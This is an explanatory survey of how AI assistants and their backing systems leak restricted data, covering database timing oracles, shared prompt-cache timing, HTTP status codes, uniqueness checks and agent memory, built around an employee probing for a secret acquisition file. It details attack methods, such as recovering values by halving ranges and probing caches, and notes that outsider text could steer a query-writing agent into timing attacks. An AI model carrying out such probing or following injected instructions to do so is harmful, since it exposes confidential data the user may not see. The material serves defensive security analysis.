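Dar and colleagues propose a remedy similar to Open WebUI's dummy password hash. When a search finds nothing, the database takes a neighboring row from the index, runs the policy on that row and discards the result. The policy then runs exactly once, whether or not the ID number exists.

They built this into PostgreSQL and tested it in 63 configurations. Average times for hidden and nonexistent rows differed by less than 100 nanoseconds. The slowdown comes from searches that find nothing. When fewer than 10% of searches found nothing, throughput fell by less than 10%, but it fell much more when such searches were common and the policy was slow to evaluate.

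The remedy works only for unique keys, which are columns where no value occurs twice. Dana searches a column where values can repeat. With a single stand-in row, a search takes the same time whether the table holds no documents about a company or one, but it still takes longer if the table holds 300. To hide all three cases, every search would have to run the policy 300 times. At half a millisecond per run, that takes 150 milliseconds, even for a company with no documents.

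Dar and colleagues think this problem is fundamental and recommend restricting row-level security to unique keys where privacy matters most. An assistant for company documents probably couldn't follow that advice, because people search by topic, author and date far more often than by document number. Even on a unique column, the restriction works only for searches for a single value. A search for a range of ID numbers can match many rows, and later attacks use range searches.

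### From existence to whole records

Espiritu and Cash showed how much more an attacker can learn when the database accepts queries with ranges and combined conditions. Their test database held one million synthetic patients and 10,000 doctors, each with their own clinic. It ran on PostgreSQL 18.1 with default settings. The attacker was one of the doctors, who connected from another machine and could send any query that reads data.

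An attacker can use an existence oracle to find a nine-digit social security number without trying each of the billion possibilities. The less-than and greater-than comparisons are leakproof too, so the timing also shows whether any hidden row falls within a range. Each answer can halve the remaining range. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, 30 halvings are enough to reach a single number.

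The search recovered 99.99% of the one million numbers in 150 minutes, using about 40 million queries. At two queries per test, that is about 20 tests per number. The average is below 30 because many numbers share the same early tests. Trying every possible number would have taken two billion queries and almost three days, according to an extrapolation from the first 100,000.

Querying by range helps only when most possible values don't occur. Nearly all of the 100,000 possible zip codes were in the table, so repeatedly halving the range took twice as many queries as trying each code in turn. Queries that combine conditions can then show which values belong to the same patient. On a sample of 100,000 rows, the best runs rebuilt every row in a little over an hour, while the least successful approach recovered 46% on average.

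Small error rates matter in this kind of search because each recovered number depends on about 30 answers in a row. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, all 30 are right with probability 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. At 99% accuracy, this falls to 74%. A wrong "no" near the start does the most damage, since the search then abandons every number in that range. But such early mistakes are less likely, because a wide range usually matches many hidden rows and takes noticeably longer to check. Espiritu and Cash point out that caching keeps the errors from being fully independent.

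Dana needs only one answer to learn whether a file on Halden exists, so compounding errors give the acquisition file no protection.

### Repetition, load and distance

Espiritu and Cash also measured how often a single yes-or-no test was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They compared two versions of the policy. The join version looks up the doctor's clinic in the table of doctors each time it tests a row. The inline version takes less time because it reads the clinic number from a setting already stored in the session. A third machine, acting as up to 96 other doctors, kept the database's processor at a chosen load.

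| Policy | Attacker's location | Processor load | 1 repetition | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join | Same region | No added load | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Join | Same region | 50% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 100.0% |
| Join | Same region | 95% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Join | About 3,000 km away | No added load | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Join | About 3,000 km away | 50% | 95.5% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
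| Inline | Same region | No added load | 72.7% | 81.4% | 89.3% | 95.6% |
| Inline | Same region | 50% | 57.1% | 58.8% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| Inline | Same region | 95% | 50.5% | 51.1% | 54.1% | 60.2% |

With the join policy, neither load nor distance gives much protection. Even at 95% load, four repetitions of the query bring the attacker's accuracy back to about 99.9%. Espiritu and Cash conclude that an attacker can also make up for distance with more queries. Their results support this at 50% load, but with no added load the accuracy stayed at about 99.8% however often they repeated the query. The remaining errors may come from disturbances long enough to spoil several measurements in a row.

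The inline policy protects bulk data much better than it protects a single fact. With eight repetitions and no added load, a test is right 95.6% of the time, which is good enough for someone who wants to know whether one file exists, but the chance of 30 correct answers in a row is only about 26%. At 95% load, a test with eight repetitions is right 60.2% of the time, which is still better than guessing. If the errors were independent, the majority answer from about 220 such tests would be right 99.9% of the time.

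Encrypting the database's files on disk made no difference, since the database decrypts the data before it searches.

In *On Vulnerability of Access Control Restrictions to Timing Attacks* (2024), Rasin, Herbick and colleagues were more skeptical that timing attacks work against policies that are quick to evaluate. They used 148,654 public salary records from San Francisco and a policy that showed the user only one department. Each query returned five rows but also matched between 2 and 232 hidden ones. The times varied so much that only one of six comparisons was statistically significant, and the researchers described the sub-millisecond differences in the 2023 attack as difficult to exploit in practice.

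The disagreement probably comes from the set-up. Rasin and colleagues restarted the database before each run to clear its cache, but a restart does not clear the operating system's cache. They say that this cache and ordinary system fluctuations made hidden data hard to detect reliably. Espiritu and Cash tested a 185-megabyte database that stayed entirely in memory. They acknowledge that this favors the attacker and that they did not test a database too large for memory. An attacker can partly get around the problem by sending each query once before timing it, so that the data is already in memory.

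Rasin and colleagues also tested a slow policy by adding a one-millisecond delay to each check. The average time then rose from 28 milliseconds with 2 hidden rows to 550 with 232. From the time alone, they estimated 86 hidden rows in a range that had 79, and 122 in one that had 105. A check could easily take a millisecond if the policy has to work out which of a client's hundreds of subsidiaries a salesperson covers, an example the researchers give.

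### Searching only the permitted rows

The remedy that Espiritu and Cash tested keeps the index but replaces post-filtering with pre-filtering. It combines a composite index with a rewritten policy. The composite index sorts rows by clinic and then by value, so that each clinic's patients form one block. The original policy put the clinic lookup inside a function that the planner can't examine. The new one states directly that the row's clinic must equal the doctor's clinic, which the planner can work out once, before the search starts. The database then looks for the value only in the block for the doctor's clinic.

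With both changes, the oracle was right between 49.0% and 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With either change alone, it was still right 100% of the time. With only the new index, the policy is still inside a function, so the planner can't narrow the search to one block. With only the new policy, the index is still sorted by value alone, so the quickest search starts by finding matching patients at every clinic.

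Those percentages have a margin of error of 2.8 points, so a small leak could remain. An attacker who was right 52% of the time would need to combine roughly 3,400 independent tests to be right 99% of the time. Espiritu and Cash found stronger evidence in the query plan, which confirmed that the database never compares the attacker's value with another clinic's rows.

This works well for clinics because each patient belongs to one clinic and each doctor works at one. An ACL is harder to index. File x may list several groups, and Dana may belong to 50. The index would need an entry for every group on every document's list, and each of Dana's searches would have to visit 50 blocks. Some policies depend on facts about each row that are too complicated for any index to express.

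Espiritu and Cash list two further drawbacks. A table with many searchable columns needs a composite index for each column the company wants to protect. Administrators who may see everything also get slower searches, because matching rows are now scattered over all the blocks. Separate indexes for each tenant would close the channel completely, but companies share a table to avoid that expense.

A smaller leak may remain. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, the statistics the planner uses to choose a query plan can reflect rows that the user isn't allowed to see. A composite index alone doesn't change this, so a large change in the hidden data could still alter the plan and therefore how long the query takes.

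Espiritu and Cash reported their attack to PostgreSQL in January 2026 and received a basic acknowledgment. They argue that effective fixes depend mainly on application developers, because the right index and policy differ from table to table.

### What a rate limit stops

Espiritu and Cash accept that heavy activity or a limit on queries may make the attack difficult in practice, but they argue that an attacker with a particular target needs few queries. For example, an attacker who already knows a patient's social security number can find the patient's age with seven yes-or-no answers, because the test data had 120 possible ages.

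The same distinction applies to Dana, because a rate limit can prevent her from copying the table but can't keep the Halden bid secret. Under Open WebUI's sign-in limit of 15 attempts every three minutes, 40 million queries would take about 15 years. Checking forty competitors at two queries each would take only 80 queries, or 16 minutes. If the server were busy and she ran each query four times, it would take about an hour.

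Another possible defense is to delay each reply, but Espiritu and Cash expect this to add high overhead because database running times vary widely.

### Agents that can query the database

None of these experiments used an AI agent, so their implications for agents are inferred and depend mostly on who writes the queries and who can time them.

If Dana can only type into a chat window, she almost certainly can't detect one hidden file, because it adds only half a millisecond to a reply that takes seconds. If reply times have a standard deviation of half a second, she would need about 20 million questions to detect the difference by averaging. But if each hidden row adds half a millisecond, a broad search that matches 10,000 of them takes five seconds longer, and Dana could notice that without timing it. She might learn that the legal department has a very large number of documents about something,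 though not what they contain.

An agent that writes its own database queries is much more like the attacker in the experiments. If it can also run programs near the database, it can time each query precisely, without noise from the slow language model. Text from an outsider could steer it to do this, as in the supplier's email example. An agent with only a query tool can't time queries itself, but PostgreSQL's command-line client can print how long each query took, and a tool that includes this in its results gives the agent the timing. Leaving durations out of tool results is an easy precaution, but it doesn't stop an agent that can run its own code from timing queries.

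Restricting the agent to a fixed set of queries would probably help more. For instance, an agent that can look up documents only by exact title can't search by range. Espiritu and Cash note that an attacker working through an application can use only the queries the application sends, and they leave open how much such an attacker could recover.

Agents may also make probing harder to spot. Rasin and colleagues suggest that administrators look for patterns of queries typical of a timing attack, but agents send many small exploratory queries during honest work. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at tasks that combined two databases. The model sent an average of 12.7 SQL queries per attempt, and about seven of them only explored tables and columns. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) also describes agents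 that send large numbers of tiny queries to find out what data exists. An administrator who saw forty short searches for company names, most of them with empty results, could easily take them for normal behavior.

The case against rate limits is weaker. Liu and colleagues write that an agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second, but 12.7 queries per attempt is modest, and a limit of a few hundred an hour wouldn't affect most such tasks. Using many agents at once doesn't necessarily speed up an attack. When Espiritu and Cash ran their attack with 16 parallel workers, the extra load disturbed their measurements so badly that they recovered only 8% of the social security numbers.

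Some features proposed to help agents could leak information about hidden rows without any timing measurement. Liu and colleagues suggest that databases give agents an estimate of a query's cost before running it, and explain why a result came back empty. An estimate based on statistics from the whole table may reveal something about hidden rows. An explanation of an empty result could be worse, because an accurate one would reveal to Dana's agent whether the database found nothing about Halden or found a file and removed it. To be safe, the database would have to prepare both the estimate and the explanation from only the rows that Dana is allowed to read.

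## Timing leakage from caches shared between users

Once an access check lets a document through, its text goes into a prompt for a language model. The server running the model often keeps some of its work on that prompt in a cache, so that it can answer similar prompts faster. The cache can reveal what other people have been reading, even when every access check is correct.

### How a server reuses the beginning of a prompt

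A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and must process them all before it can start its reply. For each token, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses when it processes later tokens. In chat models, these numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can therefore compute the keys and values for those tokens once, store them in a key-value cache and reuse them for the second prompt. It can reuse them only up to the first token that differs.

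Reuse shortens the time to first token, which is the wait before the reply begins. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026), a blog post with a small experiment, measured this wait on vLLM with a 619-token prompt and found that it was 120 milliseconds for new text and 69 for cached text. The tester then tried five guesses at another customer's prompt. The correct guess took 76 milliseconds and the wrong ones took 133 to 136. According to the post, vLLM and four other common programs look up cache entries by text alone by default, regardless of who sent the earlier prompt.

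Suppose the assistant at Dana's company starts every prompt with the same instructions, followed by any attached document and then the question. A lawyer attaches Halden's latest annual report. When Dana attaches the same report a few minutes later, her reply starts sooner than it does for other companies' reports of similar length. The report is public, so a document check rightly lets both of them use it, but Dana learns from the faster reply that somebody was just reading it. She can test the other competitors' reports in the same way. Probing for file x is harder because she would have to type its opening exactly, though that would be easier if the file were a standard form with only a name to fill in.

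Repeating a request helps much less against a shared cache than against a database. Dana's first request puts the text in the cache, so her second is fast whether or not another user had already sent it. She gets one useful measurement per text until the entry expires.

### The 2024 audit and what changed

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. The researchers compared 250 of these response times with 250 for completely new prompts. They counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

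Timing tests detected prompt caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, one customer's prompts sped up responses to an unrelated customer's prompts. For OpenAI and Azure, this happened with a model that turns text into vectors. An attacker could identify cached prompts with almost no false alarms, but would miss many of them. Accuracy was fairly stable when the prompts shared a beginning longer than about 1,000 tokens, and fell to chance as the shared beginning got shorter.

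Gu and colleagues could not recover an unknown prompt token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token and a single mistake ends the search. Laboratory attacks have since done better. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested one that tries to identify a hidden token among 467 candidates. It succeeded 92.4% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 6.2% of the time on one with 1.8 billion, which processes prompts so quickly that caching saves little time. The test server handled one request at a time, which favors the attacker.

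At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them in October 2024. OpenAI now keeps each organization's cache separate. It caches only prompt beginnings of at least 1,024 tokens, and its newer models check for matches only at certain boundaries, such as the end of a message. That should stop an attacker from guessing one token at a time. It would also stop Dana's test with the annual report if the application put the report and the question in one message with no boundary between them.

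Anthropic already kept different organizations' caches separate in 2024. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a third-party guide, lists caches as separated more finely, by workspace, on Anthropic's own service, but only by organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

Separating caches by organization doesn't stop Dana, who belongs to the same organization as the legal department. She may not even need to time the responses, because OpenAI's API reports how many tokens came from the cache. OpenAI says that an application can help prevent such probing by giving each user a separate cache key. An earlier version of the audit, *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, suggested that a company could register groups of employees as separate organizations, giving the example of a software engineer who should not have access to sensitive legal documents.

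### Documents that don't come first

Many assistants put private text, such as the user's role or earlier conversation, before the documents they retrieve. This breaks the match at the start of the prompt. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, tested the older attack on a 300-token document. When the attacker knew the text before the document, a correct guess saved 17.68 milliseconds. With the wrong text in front, it saved 0.06 milliseconds, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

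But a cache that never finds a match saves no work, so newer software such as LMCache can reuse a document's keys and values anywhere in a prompt, which brings the leak back. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, replies began after 7,656 milliseconds on average if the document was in the cache and 8,120 if it wasn't.

The private text can leak too. The stored numbers partly depend on the text that came before the document when the server first processed it, so the server must recompute some of them for each new prompt. It recomputes less, and so responds sooner, if the words just before the document are the same as last time. Sun and colleagues used this difference to guess another user's private text one token at a time, working backward from the document. They recovered all ten tokens in each of 65 tests, with about 63 requests per token. But they always included the right token among the 21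 candidates, so the tests show that timing can distinguish the right token from wrong ones, not that an attacker could come up with the right candidates.

The main remedy from Sun and colleagues pads the private text to a whole number of cache blocks and always does the same amount of recomputation where that text meets the document. In one test, correct guesses went from being 138 milliseconds faster than wrong ones to about 9 milliseconds slower, and they were slower at all five steps. Sun and colleagues regard the signal as eliminated, but an attacker can look for slow replies as easily as fast ones. Whether a 9-millisecond difference is enough to identify a correct guess depends on how much the response times vary.

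The remedy also leaves the document in a shared cache, so Dana could still find out that somebody had used it. To prevent that, Sun and colleagues propose giving each tenant a separate section of the cache.

### Adding permissions to the key

A server can keep users' cache entries separate by including something about the requester, along with the text, in each entry's lookup key. vLLM supports this by letting an extra value, called a "salt", be added to the key. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* recommends computing the salt from the customer's identity and a secret known only to the server. An agent that could choose its own salt could use the legal department's salt.

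| Added to the text in the key | Whose earlier requests can speed up Dana's |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any customer's |
| Organization | Anyone's at her company |
| Permission set | Those of colleagues in exactly the same groups |
| User | Only her own |

For a company's assistant, dividing the cache by permission set seems natural, since colleagues with the same access can share entries while Dana can't access the legal department's. But if each employee belongs to 50 groups, few will have identical permission sets, and almost everyone may end up with a separate cache.

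The company could instead attach each document's ACL to every cache entry that contains the document, and check the requester against those lists before the lookup. More people could then share entries, and Dana could never match an entry built from x. But everyone is allowed to read the annual report, so she could still detect that somebody had used it.

Estimates differ on how much speed is lost when users stop sharing a cache. Gu and colleagues expect per-user caches to keep many of the benefits, because different users' prompts rarely share long beginnings. Yan and Zhang tested a case where the prompts of 64 tenants did share a beginning. At 8 requests per second, separate caches made almost no difference (88 milliseconds against 86). At 16, close to the server's limit, separate caches raised the median wait from 542 milliseconds to 1,858.

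An assistant that starts every prompt with the same long instructions is more like the second case. Those instructions usually aren't secret from employees, so the server could store them under one key for the whole company and add the permission set to the key only from the point where documents begin.

### Delaying replies only when someone is probing

Another option is to keep the shared cache and delay fast replies so that they look like slow ones. Gu and colleagues point out that users would lose the benefit of caching, but the provider would still save processing time. Yan and Zhang's design, Mirage, delays only the replies to requests that look like probing.

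Mirage keeps a score for each user and each sensitive prefix (the beginning an attacker already knows). Every new continuation of the prefix adds 1 to the score, which otherwise shrinks by 0.5% per second. The first new continuation gets a reply at normal speed. A second one soon afterward pushes the score over the threshold of 1, and Mirage starts delaying replies. It holds the first token until the time by which about 97% of genuine cache misses would have produced one, plus a safety margin. It delays all later tokens by the same amount so that they don't arrive in a burst.

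Yan and Zhang prove a lower limit on the number of probes, k, that an attacker needs to recover a secret continuation S:

k ≥ N₁ + [H(S) − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1) − N₁] / δ.

Here N₁ is the number of probes that Mirage answers without delay, H(S) is the attacker's uncertainty about S in bits, M is the number of possible values of S, and ε is the error rate the attacker accepts. h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε, and δ is an upper limit on the total variation distance V between hits and misses once Mirage delays them. The proof counts at most one bit for each undelayed reply, which shows a hit or a miss, and at most δ bits for each delayed one. These bits must add up to at least the attacker's uncertainty about S, less an allowance for errors. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that an undelayed reply can give more than one bit, since its timing also shows how much of the text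 matched.

The theorem assumes that Mirage recognizes the prefix as sensitive, counts every guess against that same prefix, and delays every reply after the first N₁. It also assumes that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first token's timing reveals.

The remaining assumption concerns δ, which Yan and Zhang estimate at 0.06. Their estimate comes from a classifier that scored 0.53 at telling hits from misses, where 0.5 is guessing. A better classifier could find a larger difference. On the 14-billion-parameter model, classifiers that also used the later tokens scored up to 0.63, which the same conversion turns into a δ of 0.26. Part of that 0.26 may be chance, because the measure treats scores below 0.5 as if they were above it.

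If Dana wants to know which of forty equally likely competitors the lawyers are reading about, H(S) is log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. With one undelayed probe and no errors allowed, she needs at least 73 probes when δ is 0.06, or about 18 when it is 0.26. But if she only wants to know whether anyone has used the Halden report, her uncertainty is at most one bit and the minimum is a single probe, which Mirage answers at full speed. The theorem therefore gives no protection against a single question about existence, though it protects long secrets well.

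Mirage can delay the first probe too, but then it slows down every sensitive request. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a normal sensitive request took 150 milliseconds with Mirage and 149 without it. During an attack, the time rose to 418 milliseconds. Delaying the first probe as well raised the time to 417 milliseconds for every sensitive request.

Under the standard settings, the attack's success rate fell from 92.4% to 0.2%. In the test near the server's limit, the median wait was 611 milliseconds, about a third of the median with separate caches. Per-user scores are important for keeping delays rare, because Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests when all users shared one score. Yan and Zhang tested per-user scores only in simulation.

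A patient attacker could wait for the score to fall between guesses. This worked 76.5% of the time under idealized conditions, but Yan and Zhang expect a busy server to discard the victim's cache entry before the attack succeeds. Early removal is less certain on a service like OpenAI's, where customers can now pay for a minimum cache lifetime of 12 hours. Mirage hides only timing, so a provider that uses it would also have to stop reporting how many tokens came from the cache.

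### Cached answers and search results

Some applications store whole answers and reuse them for sufficiently similar questions. Reusing an answer skips the model, which saved 70 to 450 milliseconds in Yan and Zhang's tests. Questions are matched by meaning, so an attacker doesn't need the exact wording. Their attacker was right 96% to 99% of the time when identifying which of ten medical topics another user had asked about. An adapted version of Mirage reduced this to between 4% and 13%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

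If a cache stores answers, leaving permissions out of the cache key is worse than a timing leak. If the lawyer's question about Halden produced an answer based on x, the cache could give that answer to Dana.

A search cache leaks information through timing if it stores results before post-filtering. Dana's search for "Halden" then runs faster when the legal department has just made the same search. Storing filtered results under both the query and the permission set prevents this.

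### Cached decisions and revoked permissions

Access decisions can be slow, especially when they need a directory server, so a system may store them for a few minutes. Suppose it stores "Dana may not read file x" after her first request. Her second request skips the directory and gets a faster refusal. If x doesn't exist, there may be no decision to store, and the second request is as slow as the first. Dana can then tell a forbidden file from a missing one by asking twice, even if the first replies took equally long. To prevent this, the system can store a refusal under the requested name whether or not the file exists. It should also store decisions for each person separately. If it stores "sales may not read file x", Dana can infer from a fast first refusal that a colleague in sales has already tried to open the file.

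Revoking a permission creates another problem. If Dana joins the deal team and then leaves, a stored "allow" lets her keep reading x until that entry expires. The system can prevent this by deleting every stored decision about x as soon as the ACL changes, but then everyone's next request for x is slow. People whose earlier refusals were fast could infer from the delay that somebody changed the file's permissions, and so that the file exists.

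A safer method is to put a policy version number in every cache key and raise it whenever any permission in the company changes. This makes all the old decisions unreachable at once, so a slow reply shows only that some permission changed. But in a company that changes permissions every few seconds, such a cache would save very little.

Key-value entries can also outlast a permission. OpenAI offers no way to clear them manually and may keep them for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts each time somebody uses the entry. Dana can't read x from such an entry, because she has to send the text herself to get a match. But if she kept a copy and can still use the deal team's key, she can tell from a fast reply that the team is still working with the file. A key computed from her current permission set changes as soon as she leaves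 the group. A fixed team key needs replacing whenever a member leaves, after which the team gets one slow reply for each text it had cached.

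## How a direct request reveals that restricted data exists

Dana can sometimes find out whether a file exists without timing a reply. She can make a direct request, which names a single item by its title or identifier. If she asks the assistant to open a file called "Halden acquisition" and it answers "You do not have permission to open this file", that one reply confirms her guess that the file exists.

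### Existence, content and training data

Content leakage gives Dana some of the text of x, so she can learn things she had not thought of, whereas existence leakage only confirms her guess. How much that confirmation reveals depends on the file's name. The title "Termination letter, J. Ortiz, 30 June" contains most of the letter's information, so confirming that the file exists reveals the person, the decision and the date, but confirming that file 48213 exists reveals almost nothing.

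Existence leakage is also different from membership inference, which tries to find out whether a particular document was in a model's training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts the document's words. That information is in the model and stays there after the company deletes the document or changes its ACL. An existence leak comes from the current contents of a data store, so changing the reply can remove it. If Dana's company had trained its assistant on the legal department's files, it would have both problems, and fixing the replies would solve only the existence leak.

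Tests of agent memory often check only whether an answer discloses protected content. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes questions about protected facts from people who should not receive them, and its headline privacy score depends only on whether the secret appears in the output. An assistant that answers "I can't discuss her diagnosis" therefore scores as well as one that answers "I don't know", even though the first answer confirms that there is a diagnosis. The benchmark's separate labels for refusals show that the systems mostly kept secrets through forgetting or noise, not by refusing. With one search method that the researchers could audit, the top ten results omitted the conversation containing the secret for 76.7% of 73 questions. Improving a system's search without changing its refusals could therefore make it leak much more.

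### "Forbidden" and "not found"

Many agents reach their tools over HTTP, the protocol of the web, in which every reply has a three-digit status code. Code 403 means "forbidden" and 404 means "not found". If Dana requests a file on each of forty competitors and gets 403 for Halden and 404 for the rest, she learns that a restricted file on Halden exists.

The difference comes from the order in which programmers naturally write the steps:

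```
file = find(name)
if file is missing: return 404
if user may not read file: return 403
return file
```

*Status Code Diff*, parlov's documentation for a security testing tool, explains that the permission check runs only for items that exist. Other checks that come after the lookup, such as rate limits, also run only for those items.

The HTTP standard, RFC 9110 (June 2022), allows but does not require a server to hide a forbidden item by answering 404. It defines 404 to mean that the server either did not find the item or is "not willing to disclose that one exists". A 404 for a forbidden item is therefore accurate, at least to a reader who knows the standard, contrary to a developer's post on jazzy.id.au, which argues that the reply is wrong because it doesn't match the code's meaning.

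Changing 403 to 404 is not enough if other codes still depend on whether the file exists:

| Code | Meaning | How it can reveal a hidden file |
|---|---|---|
| 405 | Method not allowed | Dana tries an operation that the file doesn't support, and the reply lists the ones it does |
| 409 | Conflict | Dana tries to save a file under a name already in use |
| 410 | Gone | The legal department has deleted x for good, so Dana learns that it used to exist |
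| 412 | Precondition failed | Dana asks to create a file only if none has that name |

Some of the standard's ordinary advice makes it harder to hide x. The standard recommends 410 over 404 when the server knows that an item has probably gone for good, and it recommends that a 409 reply explain the source of the conflict. To hide x, the server has to check Dana's permissions before it chooses any of these codes.

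Hiding the file also causes problems for honest users. A person who gets a 403 knows there is something they could request access to, and the standard allows the client to try again with different credentials. After a 404, Dana's agent may report that the company has no such file, and a new member of the deal team whose permissions haven't been set up yet may waste a morning looking for it.

### Errors that depend on a secret

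A program that can't complete a step often raises an exception, an error that interrupts its normal course. Tallam and Miller point out that if an exception occurs only when a secret meets some condition, each run leaks one bit. Suppose Dana asks for a summary of everything on Halden, and the tool opens every matching file before it checks permissions. She gets a summary if only the two press cuttings exist, but the tool stops with an error if x also exists and has a password. Even if the message doesn't mention x, Dana can infer that another file exists because she knows that press cuttings don't have passwords.

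A requester who can choose the condition being tested can work out a restricted value by learning one bit per run. For example, a budgeting tool might use the confidential bid in a calculation and fail if the total exceeds a limit that Dana sets. If the bid is a whole number of millions from 1 to 1,024, she can find it in ten runs by halving the range each time, based only on whether each run fails.

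Tallam and Miller propose that tools return a structured result with a success-or-failure field instead of raising an exception, and that both outcomes follow the same steps and take the same time. The field still contains the secret bit, so this works only if the rest of the agent's plan treats both results alike and the field never reaches Dana or an agent that someone else is steering.

### Names already in use

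A system can also reveal a hidden record when it rejects a write. Suppose the company's register of the outside firms it deals with allows each name only once, and the legal department has added a hidden row for Halden. When Dana tries to add Halden as a sales lead, the database refuses because the name is already in use.

Row-level security doesn't prevent this. According to the PostgreSQL manual, uniqueness checks always bypass row security, because otherwise two rows could have the same key. Foreign key checks, which require a value in one table to match a row in another, bypass it too. If an expense claim needs a valid project code and the list of projects is hidden, Dana can learn that "HALDEN" exists because the database accepts it but rejects an invented code.

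Oleg Bartunov raised the uniqueness problem on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list (2013) while row security was still in development. The reply described it as a covert channel that was unavoidable in principle but of minor significance, since an attacker has to guess the exact value. Guessing is impractical for long random numbers, but Dana has only forty company names to try, so the argument is weak here. Each wrong guess adds a row, which leaves evidence. But if she can write to the database directly, she can make each attempt inside a transaction and cancel it afterward.

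The full message, in the archive of Postgres Pro (2013), recommends using a meaningless value as the unique key instead of a confidential one. The register could then number its rows and let names repeat. In another PostgreSQL list thread, about a proposed security extension, one participant gave the example of a legal case whose caption must stay hidden. Another replied that this would be a problem if the caption were the key, and objected that nobody had shown a complete set of design rules for avoiding such leaks. Meaningless keys can't solve every case, because some values, such as email addresses, have to be unique to be useful.

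### Two records with the same name

Databases built for military secrecy levels have another remedy, called polyinstantiation, which lets separate records have the same key at different clearance levels. The level becomes part of the key, so the database requires only the combination of name and level to be unique. Dana's attempt to add Halden now succeeds, and the register contains two rows:

| Company | Level | Status | Contact |
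|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | Deal team | Acquisition target | Finance director |
| Halden | Staff | Competitor | Press office |

Dana sees only the staff row, as she would if the legal department had never added the other row. The deal team can see both.

The drawback is that the database now has two rows that disagree about Halden's relationship to the company. If Halden moves and Dana corrects its address, the deal team's row keeps the old one. The system could show the deal team only the higher row, but then they would miss Dana's correction. If it shows both, the team's assistant has to decide which status is true. Writing is riskier because this fix for an existence leak can cause a content leak. If a lawyer tells the assistant to add a note to the Halden record and the assistant picks the staff row, Dana can see the note.

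Polyinstantiation also works best with a few levels in a fixed order. Companies have many overlapping groups, and someone who belongs to three of them might see three versions of the same record. It can't resolve conflicts over physical things either. If the legal department has secretly booked a meeting room for three o'clock, the system can accept Dana's booking for the same time, but she'll discover the conflict when she arrives. The company would do better to give the legal department its own rooms, which would prevent such conflicts, and its own set of names, so that "legal/Halden" can never collide with "sales/Halden".

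### Two agent memories

Two memory systems from 2026 show the difference between leaking a record's content and trying to hide that the record exists. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested MemClaw, their own service for storing memories that several agents share, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Each customer can divide its agents into groups called fleets. An agent is supposed to need trust level 2 to read another fleet's memories, but on 30 May 2026 a level 1 agent requested another fleet's record by its identifier and received the whole record.

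The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that fetched the record checked only that the agent and the record belonged to the same customer. This leaked the record's content, and rewording refusals would not have helped because the service did not refuse these requests. The developers fixed the check the next day and chose to return 404 so that a refusal would not disclose the record's existence. In a new test, all 36 attempts by level 1 agents to read across fleets failed, while all 36 by level 2 agents succeeded. The test counted denials but did not compare those replies with the replies for identifiers that match nothing, so it is better evidence that the fix protects content than that it hides existence.

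MemClaw may also leak the existence of a memory when an agent writes to it. Before saving a memory, it compares the text with existing memories and returns 409 if one is too similar. Margalit and colleagues found that this can block a statement that contradicts an earlier one, since "X is A" and "X is B" are nearly the same text. They do not specify whether the comparison includes other fleets' memories. If it does, an agent could write "The company's acquisition target is Alba" and learn from the refusal that a hidden memory names some target, without guessing Halden.

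*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for agent memories and an interface where a person approves or rejects new memories before agents can use them. A reviewer who works with one agent's memories might guess the identifier of a memory that belongs to another agent. To guard against this, memorywire processes each approval with a single database command that applies only if the identifier, the agent and the "pending" status all match. If any of them doesn't match, the reviewer gets the same reason, which doesn't show which condition failed.

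This design is safer than a lookup followed by a permission check. When a condition fails, the command changes no rows and doesn't return which condition failed, so the program can't reveal it in an error message. But the protection covers only actions that change memories in the review interface. For ordinary recall, Munirathinam acknowledges that a patient attacker could in principle use response times to distinguish a match from no match.

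An opaque reason also doesn't help an honest reviewer when a colleague has already dealt with the memory. When a check fails, *APPA* (2026), a system that controls where an agent may send data, instead gives the agent a list of possible remedies, such as completing a missing workflow step or getting authority for one particular call. That seems reasonable when the agent already has the data and is trying to send it somewhere, but it would be a mistake for a read request, because offering the agent a way to request access to x confirms that x exists.

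### Tool lists, approvals and missing calls

Before an agent starts work, it normally receives a list of tools, each with a name and a description. If the list includes tools that Dana can't use, an entry such as "Search the Halden data room (unavailable)" reveals the bid. A tool she is allowed to use can also reveal it, if the description of the tool's "project" setting lists every project in the company.

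It is safer to build the list from what the requester may use. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach in an operating system for agents. The agent declares what its task needs, and the system then creates an interface with only those functions. If the agent has not declared network access, its interface contains no network functions. The design has not yet been tested in experiments. A system that hides tools this way must also give the same "unknown tool" error for a hidden tool as for an invented one, or Dana can find hidden tools by guessing names, as she did with files.

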